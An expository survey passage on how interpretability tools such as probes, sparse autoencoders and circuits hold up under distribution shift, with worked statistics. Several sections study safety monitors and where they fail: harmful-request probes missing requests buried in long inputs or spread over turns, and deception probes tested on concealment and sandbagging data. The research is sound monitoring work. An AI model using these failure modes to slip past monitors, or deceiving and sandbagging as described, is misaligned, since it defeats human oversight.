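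In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on new plain statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detects whether the city and country belong together would produce this pattern, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. Testing only on plain statements would not have shown which layers to avoid.

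### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

A probe can fail in three separate ways when its inputs change. Its ranking, which AUROC measures, fails if inputs with the property no longer score above the others. Its calibration fails if a given score no longer corresponds to the same probability of the property. A fixed threshold fails if it produces too many false positives or false negatives.

Suppose a probe's raw scores ($w\cdot x+b$) follow a bell curve around 0 for harmless requests and around 3 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half the test requests are harmful, and the threshold is 2.33. Here is what four changes would do:

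| Change | AUROC | False positives | Missed | Chance that a request scoring 3 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 25% | 99% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 5% | 82% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The missed requests drop below all harmless ones | 0.75 | 1% | 25% | 99% |
| Only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | 0.98 | 1% | 25% | 8% |

The last row is a label shift. The ranking and both error rates survive it, but most alarms are now false.

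Many studies of probes report only AUROC. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and that thresholds aren't comparable between old and new data. AUROC can therefore be high on new inputs in either of the rows where all scores move together. Setting the threshold would still require labelled examples from Q or other information about the scores there.

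### How far can false positives rise?

Let $P_0$ and $Q_0$ be the old and new distributions of inputs without the property, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that the probe flags. The false-positive rate is the error rate on these inputs, so the total variation bound for benchmark errors applies to it too:

$$Q_0(S) \le P_0(S) + \mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)$$

If a probe's false-alarm rate is 1% on the old inputs without the property, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of such inputs is 0.02, the new false-alarm rate is at most 3%. The same argument applied to inputs with the property limits the rise in misses. Both limits also hold when the distance is measured between the distributions of probe scores, which is never larger than the distance between the input distributions.

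The false-positive rate can also be checked directly without labels. If at least 99.9% of requests are harmless and the probe flags 3% of all requests, the false-positive rate can't exceed 3%/0.999, barely above 3%. There is no similar check for misses, because the harmful requests that the probe doesn't flag are mixed in with the harmless ones.

Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, derive a different bound for a detector of machine-written text. The detector feeds a text to a language model, adds a learned vector to its activations to separate human from machine writing more clearly, and computes a score $s$ from the result. Its threshold $\tau$ is the lowest at which no more than a chosen share $\alpha$ of $n$ human-written calibration texts score too high. Without a shift, the true false-positive rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

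$$c_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\frac1n$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 texts and 95% confidence, $c_n$ is 4.4 percentage points. This is very cautious for a target of 1%, where the typical error would be about 0.3 points.

To allow for a shift, they assume that the Wasserstein distance between the activations for old and new human texts is at most $W$. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then for any margin $\varepsilon$ the new false-positive rate is at most

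$$\alpha + c_n + P_0(\tau-\varepsilon\le s\le\tau) + \frac{LW}{\varepsilon}$$

As in the earlier Wasserstein bound, the average difference in score between paired old and new texts is at most $LW$, so at most a fraction $LW/\varepsilon$ of the pairs can differ by more than $\varepsilon$. In every other pair, the new text can score above the threshold only if the old one scored above it or less than $\varepsilon$ below it.

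With the bell-curve scores from the table, $LW=0.01$ and a margin of 0.4, the bound is 1% + 1.7% + 2.5% = 5.2%, ignoring $c_n$. If every score rose by 0.01, the rate would hardly change. The bound is higher because it allows for a shift that affects only the texts just below the threshold. An evaluator can measure how many old texts lie there, but needs data on the new texts or an assumption to set $W$.

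In Liang and Li's experiments, a detector trained on ChatGPT's writing caught 99.95% of texts by Llama-2-70B and 83% of those by Claude Instant, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They set the threshold for that rate using the test texts themselves, so the results show that the detector's ranking of texts carried over to other models' writing, but they don't test a threshold fixed in advance.

### Probes that predict wrong answers

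The largest comparison here covers probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes and built a test framework called ProbeDrift, which keeps the test questions fixed and changes the probes' training data in five steps. The steps range from training on the same dataset the test questions come from to training on a single dataset for a different task, such as summarising instead of answering questions.

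Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Imagine discarding answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and tracking the average correctness of the rest. Plotting that average against the share discarded gives a curve, and the area under it is larger when the bad answers go first. The PRR compares this area with those for a random order and a perfect one:

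$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{area}_{\text{probe}}-\mathrm{area}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{area}_{\text{perfect}}-\mathrm{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one and negative for anything worse than random. Like AUROC, it measures only ranking. The baseline in the last row below needs no training, because it uses the probability that the model itself gave to its answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

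| Training data | Middle layer, short answers | Last layer, short answers | Middle layer, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
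| None (baseline) | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline only when its training and test data come from the same dataset. On long answers, the baseline is useless, and so is the probe after almost any shift. For Gemma-2-9B, the other model in the main comparison, the baseline scored 0.64 on short answers and beat the middle-layer probe even without a shift.

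The five steps don't form a strict scale. Several datasets from a different task made better training data than one dataset from the same task, perhaps because they were more varied. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that variety, answer length and difficulty change along with the task.

Ordinary test scores also don't show which probe design holds up better under a shift. In a smaller comparison on both models, averaging the activations over the whole answer gave a PRR of 0.58 without a shift, and using only the last token gave 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, the scores fell to 0.25 and 0.09, respectively.

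The results depend on the definition of a correct answer. The figures in the table use AlignScore, a small language model that checks whether an answer agrees with the reference. When a large language model judged the answers instead, the middle-layer probe's score on short answers fell from 0.68 to between 0.31 and 0.55, a smaller loss than under AlignScore in most settings. On long answers, the score fell from 0.33 to between 0.08 and 0.14.

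The choice of grader matters even more in training. On long answers from the same dataset, with AlignScore grading the test, a probe trained on AlignScore's verdicts scored 0.39 and one trained on the judge's verdicts scored −0.08. The questions were the same, so the gap comes entirely from what counted as correct in training.

Stacey and colleagues also tried a combination that relies on the probe for familiar inputs and moves towards the baseline for inputs far from the training data. On short answers for Llama, it scored 0.66 when the inputs had not shifted and 0.57 to 0.61 when they had, so it kept most of the probe's benefit and avoided its worst failures. It can't help with long answers because the baseline gives no useful signal there.

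In a narrower setting, a probe did remain better than the model's own confidence at detecting errors. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by irrelevant text and a question about one of the nouns. They trained a probe to read the correct action word from the activations, and used disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

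The probe stayed frozen while the inputs changed to include new words, a new kind of irrelevant text or a new amount of it. Under each of these changes, the probe's warning separated right from wrong answers better than the model's confidence did on all six models, by an average of 0.10 in AUROC. With two changes at once, it did better on five of the six. But the questions always had the same form and called for one-word answers, whereas some of ProbeDrift's settings replaced the whole task.

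### A short request in a million tokens

Google DeepMind met a more practical kind of shift when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe training them on short inputs and testing them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, most of which were ordinary code. They fixed each probe's threshold beforehand on separate short inputs, so this experiment tests the threshold as well as the ranking:

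| Detector | Harmful requests missed, short inputs | Missed, very long inputs | False positives, very long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window counts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
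| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the request | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe computes a weighted average over the tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, and each gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request then gets 98% of the total weight in an input of 1,000 tokens, but only 5% in an input of a million.

Training probes on long inputs made them work on such inputs but took 22 times the resources, because the recorded activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The windowed probe instead averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute that result. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs automatically, found another design that worked on long inputs after training only on short ones.

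Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, which give more chances for an accidental high score. If a harmless input had a million windows, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, it would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. When Kramár and colleagues took a probe trained with attention and replaced its average with a maximum over single tokens, it missed none of the harmful requests in long inputs but flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

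It is unclear from these error rates whether the original attention probe also failed to rank harmful requests above harmless ones. The probe missed 88% of harmful requests and flagged no harmless ones, as would happen if long inputs lowered all its scores. If so, a separate threshold for long inputs might have caught some of the harmful requests it missed.

Fixing the probe for one shift in inputs didn't fix it for the others. In conversations where the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, the windowed probe still missed 26% of cases, even though the training data included such conversations. The original attention probe missed 36%. Using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

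### Is there one direction for truth?

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Several studies have suggested that language models have a single "truth direction" that separates true from false statements on any subject. If so, a probe trained on simple facts should work on any kind of statement.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on nine tasks of increasing difficulty. In the later layers, probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts. They failed on statements that require counting, such as whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two reached an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. Harder statements were also longer, so length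 may account for part of the failure.

Starting the prompt with an instruction that asked whether a statement was correct also changed the direction for simple facts, leaving it almost at right angles to the old one. But instructions helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on sums with two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts when every prompt contained an instruction, but transferred only weakly without one.

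How well a probe works also depends on where the false statement appears. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), Ichmoukhamedov and Martens report that probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when small talk followed the lie. These probes read only the last token, and the small talk may have weakened that token's link to the lie.

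Adding a fixed closing sentence that asked the model to look for a lie greatly improved probe transfer from short to long conversations. An unrelated closing request to count letters also helped, but less. Some of the benefit therefore came from ending every conversation the same way.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which removes any overall rise or fall in the scores. Their results therefore concern only the probe's direction. To classify a single new conversation, a monitor would first need the average activation for conversations of that kind.

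### Deception in other settings

Probes for deception transfer best when the new examples share the structure of the training data. Bajwa and Poesio trained theirs on pairs of examples that had identical replies and differed only in whether an instruction told the model to be honest or deceptive. On a second dataset with the same structure, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992, though on only 54 examples. The best result was 0.706 on a third dataset, made up of role-playing scenarios in which the honest and deceptive replies differed. The success on the second dataset is weak evidence that the probe detects deception in general, because a probe that detected only the effect of a deceptive instruction would do equally well there.

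Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of the activations that carries over to new inputs. They trained probes on the role-playing scenarios and tested them on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on the new datasets reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

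They then broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the first 100. For each new dataset, a search found 8 to 15 components that nearly closed the gap. The probe's weights still came only from role-playing data, but the search used labels from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible but isn't a usable method. Choosing the components the original probe relied on most was no better than using all the activations.

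To choose without labels from the new data, they had a language model describe each component from the training examples that scored highest and lowest on it. The language model then rated how likely each component was to carry over, and the researchers kept 19:

| New dataset | All activations | Components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with new labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
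| Insider trading, harder set | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

On the easier insider-trading set, the original probe left little room for improvement. These results come from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and one training dataset, so it is unclear whether such descriptions would help elsewhere.

### When the new data contain less information

A probe's score can also fall because the new inputs reveal less about the property. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

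$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

To test this, Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The models saw each study's result and its sampling error, but they had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. A probe then tried to read from the activations how precise the studies were in combination, which depends on that hidden variation. These are the $R^2$ scores on the original data and on new data in which sampling error was much more important:

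| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| New data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but so did the best achievable score, because noisier studies make the hidden variation harder to infer. The activations still held about the same share of the available information, so the lower score doesn't show that the representation got worse. The models' final estimates did get worse, going from within 3% of the lowest achievable error to more than twice it.

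Comparing a probe's score with the floor matters just as much when the score is high. Garg recalculated several published results using classifiers given only the text. One earlier study trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and income level from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Classifiers using counts of words and phrases in the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes' scores don't show that the model represents its users.

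Truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers transferred much better, scoring 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the text-only classifier was at chance (0.49). This is one of the clearest cases of successful transfer, because wording that gives away the answer in one dataset doesn't help in the other.

For language models the ceiling is usually unknown, but a probe trained on the new data gives a lower limit for it. In ProbeDrift only the training data changed, so the fall from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.46 can't come from less informative test questions. For deception, the probes trained on the new datasets also rule out missing information as the main cause.

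The best AUROC for Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes requests fell from 0.996 on synthetic prompts to 0.774 on real conversations, and the reason is unclear. An earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached about 0.96 on the same conversations, so the text probably contains enough information to identify high-stakes requests. Bajwa and Poesio's 8-billion-parameter model may represent that information less clearly, or the probe may have learned something specific to the synthetic prompts. Training a second probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with some of the real conversations as training data, would help distinguish these explanations.

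## Do features and circuits found on one dataset hold on others?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can only detect a property somebody has already named. A circuit may show how a model produces a behaviour. But researchers find SAE features and circuits using a sample of inputs, P. A feature labelled "harmful requests" helps a monitor on another dataset, Q, only if it also fires on the harmful requests there.

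### Where a feature gets its meaning

An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it fires, which is zero for most features on any one input. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers name the features afterwards, by reading the texts on which each one fires most strongly.

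The name given to a feature depends on the text that supplied the activations, the random seed used in training, and the examples someone read to choose the name. Those examples can be misleading, as with neuron 221 in BERT, which seemed to stand for a different concept in each dataset.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens and matched the features of each smaller run one to one with those of the largest. The smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the largest. But for one SAE design on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Two runs on all 500 million tokens with different seeds would also learn somewhat different features, so the smaller samples may not explain the whole gap.

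They also prove that the features from smaller and larger samples converge as both samples grow, if training finds a best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. The second condition is called identifiability, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee it. For example, if "doctor" and "hospital" always occur together in the training text, in proportions that vary only a little, many different pairs of directions can reconstruct the activations equally well, and the seed determines which pair the SAE learns.

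### Does retraining find the same features?

In earlier work cited by Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, standard SAEs that differed only in their seed sometimes shared as few as 30% of their features. Song and colleagues argue that better designs can largely fix this. Their measure pairs up the features of two runs so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac1n \max_M \sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(a_i,a'_j)|$$

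Here $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of the $n$ features in each run. The score is 1 if both runs learned the same directions. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input, scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. On synthetic data with 16 known features, they recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

In theory, a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features, if each input uses at most $k$ features, no two such combinations produce the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations. The theorem requires $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ suitably chosen inputs, where $d$ is the number of features. That is 940,800 for the synthetic data, although 50,000 random inputs were enough in practice. For 16,384 features with 50 active at a time, it is more than $10^{290}$. The theorem therefore can't guarantee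 uniqueness for a language model, and the 0.80 is only an experimental result. In the synthetic test, the researchers also gave the SAE the right number of features and the right $k$, which nobody knows for a real model.

Some of the disagreement between seeds may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in subspaces that reappeared across runs. A claim about such a subspace would be safer than a claim about one feature in it. But agreement between seeds is not evidence that a feature will hold on new inputs, because both runs learned from the same text.

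### When a named feature fails to fire

Reading only the texts that activate a feature doesn't show whether similar texts also activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave 15 snippets that activated a feature to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They didn't give the model a written description of the feature, so a poor description couldn't cause a low count.

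They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened examples. Of these, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, but 82 of the 1,347 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, a feature that fires on 80% of such texts overall would fire on five or fewer about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82 but hardly any of the 23.

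People rated 79% of 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, against 83% for real examples in the same test, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. The 6% may understate how common such features are, since the filter removed about four-fifths of the sample and probably favoured simpler features. Wider SAEs, which have more features, had lower sensitivity on average.

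Feature absorption is one known reason a feature found on one dataset may not hold on another. A "maths" feature may stop firing on algebra once the SAE has a separate "algebra" feature, because training penalises two active features more than one. This becomes a problem when the mix of inputs changes. For example, a "harmful requests" feature might fire on all harmful requests except those about chemistry, which have their own feature. If chemistry makes up 5% of harmful requests in the first dataset and 40% in the second, the share that the feature misses rises from 5% to 40%.

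### One concept in five datasets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether a single feature could detect an abstract property across very different inputs. The property was answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, the reading-comprehension benchmark, to search the 131,000 features of an SAE for Gemma 2. For comparison, they trained an ordinary linear probe on the same activations. They then tried both on four other datasets:

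- IDK, which has questions in the style of SQuAD, such as "Where was the arrest?" after a passage that doesn't mention the place.
- BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage.
- Equations, some of which contain an unknown variable.
- Questions about the ages of people, some of them celebrities and some unknown.

On new SQuAD questions, the best features were correct about 80% of the time and the probe about 90%. Results on other datasets varied widely. At layer 31, several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on BoolQ. Most results were worse at layer 20, and transfer was much less reliable when features were chosen on BoolQ instead of SQuAD.

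Layer 20 did have good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had picked different ones. With 131,000 candidates, some will look good by luck. The best of them would reach only about 55% by luck on 2,000 balanced examples but could reach about 70% on 100 examples, so a feature picked this way needs a test on fresh examples. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

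Neither method was clearly better, and the probe's 10-point advantage on SQuAD didn't indicate which method would transfer. The study covers one model and one concept, and Heindrich and colleagues say their simple search may have missed better features.

### What a circuit is faithful to

To find out what a component does, researchers replace its activation and look for a change in the output. In ablation, they replace it with zero or with its average over many inputs. In patching, they usually take the value from another prompt. To test a whole circuit $C$, they keep its components and replace everything else. If $f_C(x)$ is the resulting output, a typical measure of the circuit's unfaithfulness is

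$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[d\big(f_C(x),f(x)\big)\big]$$

where $d$ measures the difference from the full model's output. This is an average over chosen prompts, just like a benchmark score. A circuit that matches the model on nine wordings out of ten and fails completely on the tenth can still look good.

Some measures hide errors even within P. For example, a model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" on every prompt of this kind, while the circuit's gap is 6 points on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. The average gap is 4 for both, so a measure that compares averages makes the circuit seem to explain the behaviour perfectly, although it doesn't match the model on any prompt.

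The effect of removing a component also depends on the value that replaces its output, which in normal use may never be zero. Other components can also compensate for a missing one, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that the amount of this self-repair varies between inputs. They compare it with experiments on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a brain region stopped the birds from singing normally, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The immediate effect of removing a part is therefore not enough to establish what that part does.

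Evidence on altered prompts comes from Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, who also cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit that a common method finds. Anani and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and then tested them on shifted prompts. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary (IOI), a harder version of it, and choosing a later year than the one in the prompt (Greater-Than). The table shows each circuit's best accuracy and the share of the model's connections it needed to reach it:

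| Task and prompts | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, original | 100% | 100%, using 30% | 100%, using 13% |
| IOI, shifted | 98% | 99%, using 80% | 100%, using 49% |
| IOI-Hard, original | 100% | 100%, using 20% | 100%, using 13% |
| IOI-Hard, shifted | 79% | 85%, using 30% | 91%, using 30% |
| Greater-Than, original | 100% | 100%, using 4% | 100%, using 1% |
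| Greater-Than, shifted | 100% | 100%, using 4% | 100%, using 0.8% |

The small Greater-Than circuit transferred well. For IOI, the ordinary circuit performed best on shifted prompts with 80% of the connections, up from 30% on the original prompts, so the smaller circuit left out some useful connections. These figures are optimistic because each circuit's size was chosen using the same prompts it was tested on.

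On the shifted IOI-Hard prompts, both circuits were more accurate than the model. A circuit that gets the right answer where the model fails is a poor description of what the model does there, though the higher accuracy may be useful.

### What circuit certificates prove

The certified circuits in the table come with a guarantee about changes to the dataset used to find them. Anani and colleagues delete each example with probability $p$, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. If it is neither present nor absent often enough to decide, the method abstains and leaves it out.

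Now suppose somebody adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all the affected examples, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the change. The component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$, and it stays above one half as long as

$$r \le \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}$$

For images, they used $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$. The right-hand side is then 1.17, so the certificate covers a single change.

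According to their theorem, the component also stays in the certified circuit after the change, but this is false as stated. Suppose the discovery method selects a component unless one misleading photograph is in the data. Without the photograph, every run selects the component. Once the photograph is added, only the runs that delete it select the component. Those are 60% of runs, which is below the 95% threshold, so this one change removes the component from the certified circuit. The argument does show that a majority of runs would still select the component.

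On larger datasets, the researchers certified up to 59 changes, which requires deleting at least 98.8% of the examples in each run. A real shift can involve far more changes, since rewording every prompt in a dataset of 1,000 counts as 1,000 changes. The guarantee covers which components the method selects, but not how well they work on new inputs, for which the evidence is experimental.

Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, ResNet-101 classified 7% of images correctly, while its certified circuits classified 94% correctly. But each class had its own circuit, which was tested only on images of that class. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would therefore have scored 100% on the crocodile class. Part of the improvement may come from removing the features of competing classes.

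Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify the circuit's output instead. For a region $Z$ made up of small neighbourhoods around chosen images, they prove that

$$\|f_C(z)-f(z)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } z\in Z$$

They connect the network and the circuit to the same input and use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. This is a worst-case guarantee and involves no average over prompts. The table shows how often circuits found by ordinary sampling passed the same check:

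| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a second, and the certified circuits were only slightly larger. A second certificate covers a continuous range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit. Circuits found by replacing those components with zeros or averages also failed often within that range.

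The networks were small vision models of the kind used in verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The region covers only slight changes to the pixels of a known image, so another photograph of the same traffic sign would usually lie far outside it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Even a circuit that matches the model on every possible input may not be the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output always equals $x_2$. One component carries $x_2$ directly. A second carries $x_1$, and a third carries the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Taking the exclusive-or of the second and third also gives $x_2$. The first component alone and the other two together are both perfectly faithful circuits, so faithfulness can't single out one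 of them as the mechanism.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because the claims are stronger than the evidence. They sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Kind of claim | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports |
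|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have caused refusal? | This change would have worked on this prompt |

The first result doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the answer. The second doesn't show that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the change will work against a new jailbreak. As for the third, researchers can check a single counterfactual directly, which doctors can't, by running the model again on exactly the same prompt with one activation changed. But they need a model of how the parts interact to learn much about other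 prompts.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same test to the main methods. An SAE finds directions that reconstruct its training data, which is an association, although people often treat the features as the model's own concepts. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, but the result applies only to the prompts and kind of ablation used. Identifying a concept also requires data with the right variation. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no method can determine from them which of the two a feature represents, and an interpretation of the feature may fail on data where they vary separately.

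For carrying a result to new conditions, they point to transportability, a theory developed by Pearl and Elias Bareinboim. In a simple case, let $z$ be the kind of request and $do(h)$ the change to the activations. Then

$$q(\text{refuse}\mid do(h)) = \sum_z p(\text{refuse}\mid do(h),z)\,q(z)$$

The reweighting formula for benchmarks also applies to interventions. Suppose an intervention makes a model refuse 95% of plain harmful requests and 40% of those disguised as role-play. If 90% of the test requests are plain and the rest are role-play, the model refuses 89.5% overall. If only 20% of attackers' requests are plain, it refuses 51%. As with benchmarks, the calculation assumes that the effect within each kind of request stays the same. It can't account for an untested kind of jailbreak, because the refusal rate for that kind is unknown.

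### Probes that find unused directions

A probe provides evidence of association, and the gap between that and intervention can be large. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen explain how the usual way of fitting a probe can cause it. For a direction along which activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the target, regression on $n$ examples gives a weight of

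$$w=\frac{c}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

when the directions are the principal components of the activations. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and it is zero in an unregularised probe.

Suppose the model uses a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, and doesn't use another direction with a variance of 0.0001. With 8,000 examples and a target variance of 1, sampling noise typically gives the unused direction a covariance of about 0.00011 with the target. Without regularisation, the used direction gets a weight of 0.5 and the unused direction gets a larger weight of 1.1. With $\lambda=80$, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.01, respectively.

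Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older model, with the birth years of 8,000 people. To see whether the model used a direction, they took the activation for one person, replaced its value along that direction with another person's, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved accordingly:

| How they found the direction | Variation in birth year left unexplained | Error after the swap |
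|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 7% | 13.7 |
| Regularised probe | 25% | 7.1 |
| Training directly on the effects of swaps | 69% | 6.4 |

The error is the average squared difference, in decades, and doing nothing also gave 13.7. The probe that decoded birth years best therefore found a direction with essentially no effect on the answer. Its 7% is too favorable, because the researchers measured it on the same examples they had used to fit more than 4,000 weights. But sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened in a toy transformer for which they used every possible input sequence up to a fixed length.

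Regularisation only halved the error, and the researchers chose its strength by measuring the effects of swaps. Regularisation makes a probe less likely to rely on accidental patterns in P, but a separate intervention is still needed to show that the model uses what the probe finds.

### Reasons to expect stable structure

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives one reason to expect features to be more stable than these failures suggest. Its argument starts from the architecture of transformers, in which several important steps are linear, including the last one, which turns activations into scores for the next token. A linear readout computes $w\cdot h$ from an activation $h$, so anything at right angles to $w$ has no effect on it. So if one readout extracts a feature in every context, the information it uses must lie along the same direction in every context.

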